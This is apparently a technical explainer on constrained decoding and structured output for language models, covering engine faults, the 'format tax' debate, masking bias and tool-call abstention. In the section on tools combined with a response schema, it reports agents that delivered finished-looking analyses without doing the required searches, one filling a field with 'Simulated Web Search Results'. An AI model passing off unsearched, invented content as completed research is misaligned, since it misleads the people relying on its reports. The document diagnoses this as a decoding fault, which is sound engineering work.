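Engines can also fail during generation. In *tool_choice*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, paolovic describes a fault with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on vLLM 0.24.0, which used XGrammar to enforce the format. The request asked the model to say hello, turned off its thinking mode and set `tool_choice` to `required`, which obliges the model to call a tool. With one tool, the server returned an internal error. With four tools and no output limit, the request hung until the client stopped waiting.

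The server's logs from 24 July show that the grammar rejected tokens the model had already produced. A correct mask prevents this by giving blocked tokens zero probability, so the sampler can't pick them. The mask must therefore have been either out of sync with the parser or inactive at that point. Paolovic suspects that one of the rejected tokens is a special token from the model's thinking mode, which the grammar for tool calls did not cover.

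The log also shows four tokens rejected together. That would fit speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. The engine then needs a mask for every position in the draft and must move its parser back when the model rejects part of it, which creates more opportunities for such errors. It is unclear from the post whether speculative decoding was on, and neither explanation has been confirmed.

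Two workarounds succeeded. Setting `tool_choice` to `auto` lets the model choose whether to call a tool, so a call is no longer guaranteed. Naming one specific function also worked, but the harness must then select the tool the task needs in advance.

Other engines have had faults too. MLC's paper reports that llguidance, a competing engine, produced empty replies from the small model Qwen3-0.6B when running in SGLang, and made Llama 3.1 8B drift from English into other languages. Both faults would be hard to trace to the grammar engine because they look like mistakes by the model. Running the same request without the constraint is a quick way to check. If a request hangs, an output limit and a timeout in the harness at least produce an error that the program can handle.

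## What a required format does to the correctness of the answer

Even when the grammar engine works correctly, a model that solves a problem in plain prose may get it wrong when required to answer in JSON. Researchers disagree about the cause of this loss in task performance, which is called the format tax. Some blame the instruction to use the format, because the model has to solve the problem and produce valid structure in the same text. Others blame constrained decoding, because blocking tokens that would break the format pushes the model away from the text it would otherwise have written. If constrained decoding is the cause, it may be better to turn it off, ask for JSON and validate the reply, but this gains nothing if the cause is the instruction.

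### Where the dispute began

The dispute goes back to the 2024 experiments by Tam and colleagues. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0 percent in plain text and 74.7 percent when the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema. When the prompt also specified the fields, the average fell to 49.3 percent and varied widely with the prompt's wording. Broken JSON can't explain the drop, because only 0.13 percent of the model's JSON replies on this task failed to parse.

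A required format doesn't make answers less accurate on every task. On a medical dataset where the model picks one of 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode than in plain text. Tam and colleagues suggest that a strict format hinders reasoning but reduces mistakes in selecting an answer from a list.

Their paper also contains early evidence that constrained decoding is not the only cause of lower accuracy. GPT-4o mini scored 91.7 percent on GSM8K with OpenAI's Structured Outputs, compared with 87.2 percent when the prompt only requested the format and 94.6 percent in plain text. Enforcing the schema also produced higher scores than requesting the format on the other two reasoning tasks, by 0.3 and 1.3 points, although the scores varied by more than that between prompts.

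### How masking shifts probabilities

Masking gives forbidden tokens zero probability and rescales the rest. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, work out how far this moves the model at each step. Let $h_t$ be the prompt plus the text so far, $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ the model's probability for token $a$, $A(h_t)$ the set of allowed tokens, and $\alpha(h_t)$ the feasible mass, which is their total probability. After masking, an allowed token has the probability $q(a \mid h_t) = \pi(a \mid h_t)/\alpha(h_t)$, so every allowed token becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/\alpha(h_t)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is the average logarithm of that factor:

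$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{a \in A(h_t)} q(a \mid h_t)\,\log\frac{q(a \mid h_t)}{\pi(a \mid h_t)} = \log\frac{1}{\alpha(h_t)}$$

With natural logarithms, a feasible mass of 0.99 gives a distortion of 0.01, a mass of 0.30 gives 1.20, and a mass of 0.01 gives 4.61. Over a reply of $T$ tokens, the distortions add up:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reply}} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\alpha(h_t)}\right]$$

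Reddy and colleagues call this sum the projection tax. For the six-step reply in the previous section, it comes to 2.31.

A large sum does not prove that the answer got worse. In that example, the opening brace alone contributes 1.20, but both permitted replies begin with that brace, so forcing it does not favour either. Reddy and colleagues also show that the expected score cannot change by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Once the sum reaches 2, this limit is at least 100 percentage points, so it excludes no possible change in the score.

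Masking distorts the choice between valid answers when some of them have openings that the model usually continues in ways the grammar forbids. Suppose a model starts its reply with "0" 90 percent of the time and with "1" 10 percent of the time. The total probability of a valid continuation is 1 percent after "0" and 90 percent after "1".

| Start | Probability of the start | Valid continuations after it | Valid text overall | Share with masking | Share among valid texts |
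|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| "1" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 10% | 91% |

Both starts can still lead to a valid text, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged and the model picks "0" 90 percent of the time. But of the valid texts the model would write without a mask, only about 9 percent begin with "0" (0.009 divided by 0.099). Masking makes the smallest possible change at each step but not over the whole text. Its total distortion here is 4.16, compared with 2.31 for sampling from the valid texts in their original proportions.

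A mask that blocks tokens the schema forbids could make an agent set the wrong status on a ticket. Say the status field permits only `in_review` and `done`, but the model's preferred value is `in_progress`. The model starts with `in_`, which the mask allows because `in_review` is still possible. The mask then blocks `progress`, and the ticket goes to review, although the unconstrained model would almost never have written `in_review`.

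The bias can appear even when the model has no preference. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which the model assigns equal probability to every string of three binary digits, and the format requires exactly one 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each come up a third of the time. With masking, 100 comes up half the time and the other two a quarter each, because the sampler chooses 0 or 1 as the first digit with equal probability, although two valid strings start with 0 and only one starts with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) sets out the correction, which is to weight each token by the total probability of all valid texts that could follow it, but a real schema permits far too many texts to add up. A harness could instead sample without a mask and discard invalid replies, but in the "0" and "1" example it would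 need about ten attempts for each valid one.

### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They hold the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning fixed, and assume that the grammar permits the correct answer $Y^*$. Its probability with masking is then

$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t \alpha_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

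where $\alpha_t$ is the feasible mass at each step on the way to $Y^*$. No feasible mass is greater than 1, so the division can only raise the probability.

Both results are correct, as the table shows. If the right answer begins with "1", the unconstrained model writes it in valid form 9 percent of the time and the masked model 10 percent, so masking does no harm by this measure. But in the other 90 percent of cases, the masked model produces a valid object with the wrong answer. Without the mask, most of those cases would have been invalid replies, which a harness can detect and retry.

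The proof also assumes that a right answer in the wrong format counts as incorrect, so it does not apply when a person or a lenient extractor could have found that answer. It also does not cover reasoning that the model writes inside the constrained object. Nguyen and colleagues say that in that case the constraint can make a correct answer more or less likely, depending on which lines of reasoning it removes.

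Their experiments mostly test the favourable case. On a task that asks for the last letters of several names, one model first reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer as plain text. Constraining only the extraction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six Qwen models in the comparison. The grammar also specified what a possible answer looks like, so part of the gain came from extra information about the task.

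### Evidence that the instruction is to blame

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) made the broadest attempt to separate the two causes. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended writing. Each model answered without a required format, with a prompt requesting JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and with the same prompt plus constrained decoding.

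On the open-weight models, a prompt with the grammar and examples lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the constraint lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant change. In 36 of those, the change appeared with the prompt alone, without the constraint.

Averages over all of the study's prompts and the three reasoning tasks show how much the models differ:

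| Model | Accuracy without a format | Change when requested | Change when also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
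| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Three of the four closed models lost nothing when the prompt requested a format. All four are small or fast versions, not the providers' strongest models, but the table shows that a model can learn to avoid the loss. The large drop for GPT-5.4 nano comes from the formats other than JSON. On mathematics with an enforced XML grammar, its score fell by 59.4 points because it filled the answer tag with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With enforced JSON, its score rose by 2.2 points on the same problems.

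Lee and colleagues link the loss to the length of the reply. The formatted reply was shorter than the free one in 71 percent of pairs, and the median difference over all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned wrong least often when the two replies had similar lengths, and more than 40 percent of the time when the lengths differed most. The pattern was the same with and without the constraint. This suggests that the request for a format leads the model to skip reasoning. Part of the effect is noise, however, because the models answered each question only once per condition, at temperature 1, so some answers would have changed without any format.

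Several research groups are working on sampling methods that correct the bias in masking. These methods can recover only the loss in correctness that masking causes, so they won't help much if most of the loss has another cause.

### Evidence that the decoder is to blame

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a similar comparison on 200 GSM8K problems and found the reverse:

| Model | Cost of the request | Cost of the decoder | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
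|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 25.3 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | −5.7 | 4.4 | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | −4.2 | 1.2 | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |

Asking for JSON raised the scores of two of the three models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered the number of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly by about a quarter of the total. Each figure is an average of five runs, but Verma considers the enforced score for gpt-oss-20b less reliable than the rest.

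Reddy and colleagues also attribute the loss in accuracy to the decoder. On MATH-500, putting the schema in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points in six Qwen2.5 and Llama models. Constraining the decoder then lowered it by another 9.4 to 27.6 points. Lee and colleagues used the same benchmark, so the choice of task alone cannot explain why the results conflict.

### Why the studies disagree

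The scoring rule accounts for much of the conflict. When Reddy and colleagues split the loss between prompt and decoder, they counted a right answer even if the reply broke the format. Their main results use a stricter rule, by which a reply must be both correct and valid. These are the MATH-500 scores under both rules, in percent:

| Model | No format | JSON requested, any correct answer | JSON requested, correct and valid | JSON enforced |
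|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

With the decoder, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 27.6 points below the lenient score and 3.2 points above the strict score. A harness that requires a valid object would have rejected many of the correct answers that the decoder seems to have lost.

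In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a study of three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, enforcing a schema lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. The share that was both correct and usable hardly changed, from 12.0 to 11.0 percent. But the harness could no longer detect most of the failures, because valid objects with wrong answers rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent of all replies.

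The backslash problem that Galeone and colleagues found with LaTeX formulas in JSON may also have affected the MATH-500 answers. That would explain why so many answers were correct but invalid without the mask, and valid but wrong with it. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge whether two mathematical answers were equivalent, which cut the measured loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 to 6.6 points. Escaping can't explain all of the loss, because Reddy and colleagues also found losses on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers.

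The effect also depends on how hard the task is. When asked for JSON, Qwen3-8B gained 4.2 points on GSM8K in Verma's test but lost 11.5 points on MATH-500 in Lee and colleagues' tests. Enforcing JSON then lowered its score by 1.2 points on GSM8K and 5.2 on MATH-500. GSM8K's word problems need only a few steps, which fit easily into a JSON field, while MATH-500's competition problems need long derivations that a format can cut short.

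The largest figure in the dispute, 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, seems to come more from the set-up than from the model. Reddy and colleagues tested the same model on GSM8K with enforced JSON and measured 80.9 percent. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) reported 76.4 to 82.8 percent, depending on the wording of the schema keys. Verma's 55.2 percent is more than 20 points below all of these. The schemas used by Reddy and colleagues and by Le had a field for reasoning before the answer. Verma names the engine and the task but not the schema's fields, so a schema with less room for reasoning is one possible cause.

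Token limits can create an apparent format effect where none exists. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2 percent without a format, far below its usual level of about 92 percent, because its thinking mode was on and the limit cut off its long reasoning before the answer. In a separate test, the same model's GSM8K score rose from 51.6 percent with a limit of 256 tokens to 93.2 percent with 1,024. Lee and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per reply, so truncation should have affected their results less.

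The evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy has more than one cause. Requesting a format lowers weaker models' accuracy on problems that need long reasoning. The loss from the decoder itself depends on the schema, and it largely disappears when only valid replies count. For models that lose a lot of accuracy under a grammar, Verma suggests requesting the format without enforcing it, which is good advice only if the model reliably writes valid JSON when asked.

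### Reason first, format second

Most of the loss disappears when the model finishes reasoning before it has to follow the format. In the two-step method that Tam and colleagues introduced, the model first answers a prompt with no format instructions, then converts its answer in a second call. Lee and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single formatted reply. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 2. The method requires a second call and about twice as many tokens.

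Extended thinking needs only one call, because the model writes hidden reasoning before its visible reply and the format applies only to the reply. Thinking raised scores by 9.2 points on average. It improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11, most of which were logic puzzles. It also did little to help with writing. When Qwen3-8B had to write in LaTeX, a judge's quality score fell by 13.7 points with one call and no thinking, 11.9 with thinking, and 6.1 with two calls.

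Reddy and colleagues combine the two-step method with a grammar and call the result draft-conditioned constrained decoding:

1. The model writes a draft with no constraint.
2. The harness adds the draft to the prompt.
3. A model, either the same one or a smaller one, writes the final object under the mask.

Including the draft in the prompt makes the required object a more likely continuation, which raises the feasible mass. On MATH-500, the feasible mass for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.46 to 0.82. On GSM8K, the share of replies that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2 to 39.0 percent for that model and from 81.6 to 91.3 percent for Qwen2.5 7B.

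One example of the method uses the equation $3(2x-1) = 81$ and a schema with only an answer field. With ordinary masking, the model answered 27, which is the value of $2x-1$. With a draft, it gave the correct answer, 14. The schema left no room to write down the intermediate step, so the example shows the benefit of space to reason as much as the benefit of a higher feasible mass.

Extra tokens account for part of the gain from drafting. On MATH-500, a draft raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's score from 15.0 to 38.2 percent. When both methods had the same total of 600 tokens, the model scored 14.0 percent without a draft and 17.4 percent with one. Drafting added a modest amount of running time, with Qwen2.5 7B taking 1.78 minutes instead of 1.57 to complete all 500 problems on one H100 GPU.

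A draft also limits how good the final answer can be. In tests of four models, the second step turned a wrong draft into a right answer at most 3.3 percent of the time, and it made 16 to 27 percent of the correct drafts wrong. If escaping causes some of those errors, a harness could avoid them by having the model answer in plain notation.

It is less clear whether extended thinking works as well as a separate draft. In one test by Reddy and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 63.2 percent on MATH-500 without a required format. It scored 62.6 percent with the draft method, but only 51.2 percent when it thought freely and then answered under a mask. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss on MATH-500 after thinking, but their smallest model was twice as large. With a small model, it is worth testing both methods.

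### Field order and field names

A reasoning field can help only if it comes before the answer, because a model writes from left to right and later text cannot influence what it has already written. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reason in every reply on the last-letter task. It therefore answered without any reasoning, which explains much of its poor score. With Anthropic's strict mode, a developer who wants reasoning first should make both the reasoning and answer fields required.

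A required reasoning field can produce more correct answers than free text. With no required format, OLMo 3.1 32B answered 16 percent of the logic puzzles with a guess and no reasoning. According to Lee and colleagues, a reasoning field prevented this because the model had to fill it in. When those guesses were excluded, most of the model's apparent gains from structured output disappeared.

The names of fields also matter, because the model reads each name before it writes the value. Le compared a reasoning field called `steps` with one called `Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps`. The name could appear in the schema shown in the prompt, in the schema that the decoder enforced, or in both. These are the GSM8K scores of four of the seven models, in percent:

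| Model | `steps` in both | Long name enforced only | Long name in the prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 |

When the decoder forced the long field name but the prompt called the field `steps`, Qwen2.5 7B gained 7.8 points and Llama 3.2 3B lost 12.1. The mismatch seems to have caused the Llama model's loss. The same model gained 8 points when the prompt and the decoder both used the long name.

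Most applications show the model the same schema that they enforce, so the most useful comparison is between the first and last columns. The long name raised the GSM8K scores of six of the seven models by 3.3 to 14.3 points and lowered Qwen2.5 3B's score by 2.0 points. On MATH-500 it also helped six of the seven, but most of those gains were small. A descriptive field name is therefore an easy change to try, as long as the prompt and the schema match.

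The type of a field can also affect accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues changed the answer field on GSM8K from a string to an integer, Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell from 49.4 to 45.9 percent. They report a drop from 81.6 to 63.0 percent for the 3B model, but their main results give its starting score as 73.2, which would make the drop about 10 points. An integer field leaves no room for a unit or an unfinished calculation, so the model has to give a number immediately.

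### When tool calls are already valid

The experiments so far mostly use mathematics, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the schema carries information about the task. A calendar test by Ray suggests that enforcing a schema can make function calls much less accurate. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calls that create a meeting. Every call was valid with or without an enforced schema, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5 percent with a prompt alone to 48.0 percent with the schema enforced. Nearly all the errors with the schema enforced were in the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

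Masking alone can hardly explain this drop. Under greedy decoding, if a reply already fits the grammar, each of its tokens is both allowed and the most probable, so the mask changes nothing. The two conditions must have differed in some other way. For example, the grammar may have imposed a field order or spacing style that the validator did not check. A developer who sees such a drop should compare the raw text of both versions before blaming the model.

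Verma's tool-calling test gave the result one would expect from the mathematics. It used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, and checked whether each call named the expected function and arguments. Each model answered 40 such requests in each of five runs:

| Model | Valid calls, no schema enforced | Valid calls, schema enforced | Correct calls, no schema enforced | Correct calls, schema enforced |
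|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

For Llama and Mistral, whose calls were already valid, the schema did not improve correctness. Llama 3.1 8B also lost 25.3 points to an enforced format in Verma's GSM8K test, so the effect on a single model can depend on the task. Qwen3-8B gained 15.5 points in validity but only 5.5 in correctness. The likely reason is that only some of its broken calls had the right content, so fixing the format left most of them wrong. Even when every call was valid, each of the three models got more than 40 percent of them wrong.

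## When a schema blocks a tool call or the choice to make none

A grammar can rule out actions as well as malformed text. If it excludes the text of a tool call, the model cannot make the call. The model still has to write something that fits the schema, so the parser and validator accept the reply, and a harness that checks only the format cannot detect the missing step.

### Tools and a response schema in the same request

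Fangzheng Li, Aimin Zhang and Chen Lv came across this problem in a commercial agent that analyses trade inquiries. The agent was supposed to look up a buyer with search tools and then return its analysis as a JSON object. When the tools and a response schema were both enabled, it returned the object without searching.

*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, published in June 2026, tested seven models with tools only, with a schema only, and with both. The prompt told the model to search the web for an importer of LED strip lights, query a knowledge base for product standards, and base its analysis on the results. The schema had four fields, including `buyer_background` and `recommendations`. Each model ran the prompt five times in each condition.

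| Model | Runs with a tool call, tools only | Runs with a tool call, tools and schema | Valid JSON, schema only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SGLang | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on vLLM | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
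| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Five runs are weak evidence, because a model that still called tools 45 percent of the time would make no call in five runs about one time in twenty. But the researchers also sent Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more than 200 other queries, covering ten companies and eight markets, and none of them produced a call. They found no calls in the raw output stream either, so the parser had not lost them. A schema with one to three fields had the same effect as a large one, and even setting `tool_choice` to `required` made no difference.

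The models filled in the schema without the information they were supposed to look up. GPT-OSS-20B returned empty lists, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gave the buyer's background as "Simulated Web Search Results". Some replies set `need_search` to true, but no search followed. In an agent loop, a reply without a tool call normally ends the turn, so the harness would deliver these replies as the finished analysis. The share of valid replies would be 100%, but counting the runs without any tool call would reveal the fault.

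### The mask at the first token

Li, Zhang and Lv traced the cause through version 0.5.9 of the serving engine SGLang. SGLang passes the response schema to XGrammar, which enforces it with a mask. Qwen models start a tool call with a tag in angle brackets. The researchers checked which tokens the grammar allowed at three positions:

| Position in the reply | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | `{` | `"`, `<`, the tool-call tag, `websearch` |
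| Start of a field name | `"` | `{`, `<`, the tool-call tag, `websearch` |
| Start of a value | `"` | `{`, `<`, the tool-call tag, `websearch` |

The first row alone explains the result. Suppose the model gives the tool-call tag a probability of 99 percent and the opening brace 0.5 percent. The mask removes the tag and the brace rises to 100 percent, so the model begins its final answer instead of calling a tool.

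JSON permits an angle bracket inside a string, so the paper's claim that the grammar never allows one is slightly too strong. A model could write the tag in the middle of a field, but by then the reply is already an answer object, and the researchers found no such tags when they searched the text.

The trace also shows why further training did not help. The researchers tested four trained variants, including one trained on 6,000 examples and one trained with reinforcement learning, and none called a tool with the schema on. Training changes the probabilities the model computes, but the mask then sets the tag's probability to zero whatever the model has learned.

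The direct evidence covers Qwen's notation on SGLang. The researchers saw the same result on vLLM and take this as a sign that the cause lies mainly in the model. But both engines used XGrammar to enforce the schema, so the results would also match if the mask alone were the cause. The developer he-yufeng independently described the fault in April 2026, in a proposed change to vLLM called *fix: clear response_format when tool_choice is auto to allow tool calls*. GPT-5.4-mini kept calling tools, perhaps because OpenAI's software applies the schema only to final answers, but outsiders can't inspect that software.

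Li, Zhang and Lv also hypothesise that models give a schema priority over the choice of an action, and they call this constraint priority inversion. They did not test the hypothesis. Their main evidence is the replies with `need_search` set to true, but a model that recognised the need for a search and could not start one would write the same thing. A test would have to leave the tool call possible, for example by putting the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. If the calls still disappeared, the mask could not be the reason.

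### Tools first, schema second

The researchers' remedy is to separate the two constraints in time:

1. The harness calls the model with tools on and the schema off. The model makes as many calls as it needs, and the harness collects the results.
2. The harness adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again, with tools off and the schema on, for the final answer.

With this two-pass method, every session made five to eight tool calls, and every final answer was valid. The tests ran only five rounds per condition, so the 100 percent success rate is weak evidence about rare failures. It does show that the models could both call tools and produce valid answers when the mask did not block tool calls.

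The method needs an extra model call, which has to process the original request and all the tool results. The paper compares two rounds with one, but the single round did none of the research. A working agent loop already calls the model again after each tool result, so the method adds only the final formatting step to such a loop.

If a fact turns out to be missing in the second pass, the model can no longer look it up. The schema therefore needs a field where the model can report what is missing, so that the harness can return to the first pass.

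### A grammar with both branches

A different grammar would make the second pass unnecessary. In simplified notation:

```
reply  ::= call | answer
call   ::= opening_tag arguments closing_tag
answer ::= object_that_fits_the_response_schema
```

At the first token, the mask now allows both the tool-call tag and the opening brace. The grammar then enforces the tool's arguments if the model picks the tag, or the response schema if it picks the brace. After a tool result, the harness calls the model with the same grammar, so the model can call a tool again or answer.

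The structural tags in MLC's XGrammar-2 constrain only the tool call. They accept any text outside a call, so the developer still has to add the response schema as an alternative. Anthropic's interface already supports both a tool call and a response that follows a schema. In an example from its documentation, a user asks for help planning a trip to Paris, and the request includes a strict flight-search tool and a response schema with a summary and next steps. According to Anthropic, the model may call the tool first or respond with JSON, and the harness checks which of the two it received.

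The change that he-yufeng proposed for vLLM is simpler. It drops the response schema when a request offers tools and lets the model decide whether to use them. This makes tool calls possible again, but nothing enforces the format of the final answer, so the harness has to validate it. The first version would also have dropped the schema for requests that explicitly turned tool calls off, but he-yufeng corrected this after a review. The change was still unmerged at the end of May 2026.

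### Three conditions for measuring abstention

The opposite mistake is to call a tool when none fits. An agent with tools for weather and calendars should use neither to answer a legal question. Correctly deciding to make no call is known as abstention. A grammar can make abstention less likely even when it includes a valid way to abstain.

In *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), Janghoon Lee measured this in August on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 200 queries came from MetaTool, a public benchmark for tool selection. Each query appeared once with ten tools that included a suitable one, and once with ten unsuitable tools. In the second case the right answer was `None`, which the prompt told the model to give when no tool applied. Lee ran every query in English and in Korean but kept the tool names and instructions in English.

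A grammar restricts the tokens a model can write, and it also determines where the reply ends. A model that may write only a tool's name loses its room to explain as well as its choice of words. Comparing a free reply with a constrained one would combine the two effects, so Lee added a condition between them:

| Condition | What the model may write | Where the reply ends |
|---|---|---|
| Free | anything | after at most 256 tokens |
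| Short | anything | at the first line break |
| Constrained | one of the ten tool names, or `None` | within the same one-line limit |

If $A$ is the accuracy in each condition, the total change splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{constrained}} - A_{\text{free}} = (A_{\text{short}} - A_{\text{free}}) + (A_{\text{constrained}} - A_{\text{short}})$$

The first part is the effect of the stopping rule, and the second is the effect of the restriction to a list. The experiment took 36,000 requests, one for each combination of three models, two languages, three conditions, 400 items and five random seeds.

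### Fewer correct abstentions, more correct tool choices

The middle columns of this table show how the two effects add up on queries with no suitable tool, and the last column shows the total change on queries that needed a tool. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model and language | Correct abstentions, free | Effect of stopping rule | Effect of restriction | Total change in abstention | Total change in tool choice |
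|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

Abstention got significantly worse in four of the six cases and significantly better in none. In the second row, the stopping rule lowered the score by 20 points and the restriction raised it by nearly as much, so comparing only free and constrained replies would have shown almost no effect. The results did not support Lee's prediction that the restriction would break more abstentions in Korean than in English.

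Tool choice improved in all six cases. The 4B model's gains of about 60 points overstate the improvement, because its free replies often named several tools, which Lee's scoring counted as wrong. In English, stopping at the first line break accounted for 53.7 points of the gain, and the restriction added 5.9.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what share of requests need no tool. In English, the gain and the loss cancel out when that share is about 30 percent for the 1.7B model and 87 percent for the 4B model. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which is wrong for an agent whose unnecessary call might delete a file or send an email.

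### Repaired answers and broken ones

The restriction turned 698 wrong abstention replies into correct ones. In the short condition, 545 of these had contained no readable answer, neither a tool name nor `None`. None of the 698 was a correct decision that the scoring rule had rejected. Lee concludes that the grammar mostly repairs unreadable output and does not improve the model's judgment. The accuracy figures imply that the restriction also turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into wrong answers.

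The masking calculation suggests how this can happen when `None` is on the list. Suppose a model is about to write "There is no suitable tool" and gives "There" a probability of 90 percent, the name of a weather tool 6 percent and `None` 4 percent. The mask removes "There", which leaves the weather tool with 60 percent and `None` with 40. The model would probably have abstained without the mask, but its most probable permitted answer is now a tool call.

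Lee's data partly support this explanation. For the 1.7B and 4B models, abstentions broke more often when the mask removed more probability from the first token, but the 0.6B model did not show this pattern.

The sizes of these effects may not carry over to deployed agents, because Lee sent the prompts as plain text, without the chat format that the models normally use. In a separate check with the chat format, the share of unreadable replies from the 0.6B model in English fell from 48.5 to 1.8 percent, so a grammar would have far fewer to fix. But the mask would also have removed more of the probability at the first token in every case, so the losses could be larger. Lee did not measure abstention with a grammar in the chat format.

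Results from other models are mixed. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) also used MetaTool and restricted replies to a tool name or `None`. The restriction lowered correct abstentions from 83.6 to 60.9 percent for Qwen2.5 3B and left them at about 78 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. It raised them from 43.6 to 72.3 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and from 53.5 to 66.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, the two models with the lowest rates without it. In an exploratory analysis of sixteen models, Lee likewise found that the restriction did more harm to models that abstained well without it.

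Tool names can also matter. When *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* renamed the tools to match the names Qwen2.5 3B tended to produce, the model's abstention score under the restriction recovered from 60.9 to 74.5 percent.

### A valid form for every legitimate action

Every legitimate action needs a valid form in the schema, including doing nothing and reporting a problem. The file-editing schema from the first section breaks this rule if it governs the whole reply. It accepts only a path, an old text and a new text, so an agent that finds the timeout already set to 60 still has to propose an edit. A better schema would have a field called `step` that accepts several kinds of object:

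| Situation | Valid reply |
|---|---|
| The old line is in the file | `{"step": {"kind": "edit", "path": "app/config.py", "old_text": "TIMEOUT = 30", "new_text": "TIMEOUT = 60"}}` |
| The agent has not read the file yet | `{"step": {"kind": "read", "path": "app/config.py"}}` |
| The timeout is already 60 | `{"step": {"kind": "no_change", "reason": "TIMEOUT is already 60"}}` |
| The file does not exist | `{"step": {"kind": "problem", "message": "app/config.py not found"}}` |

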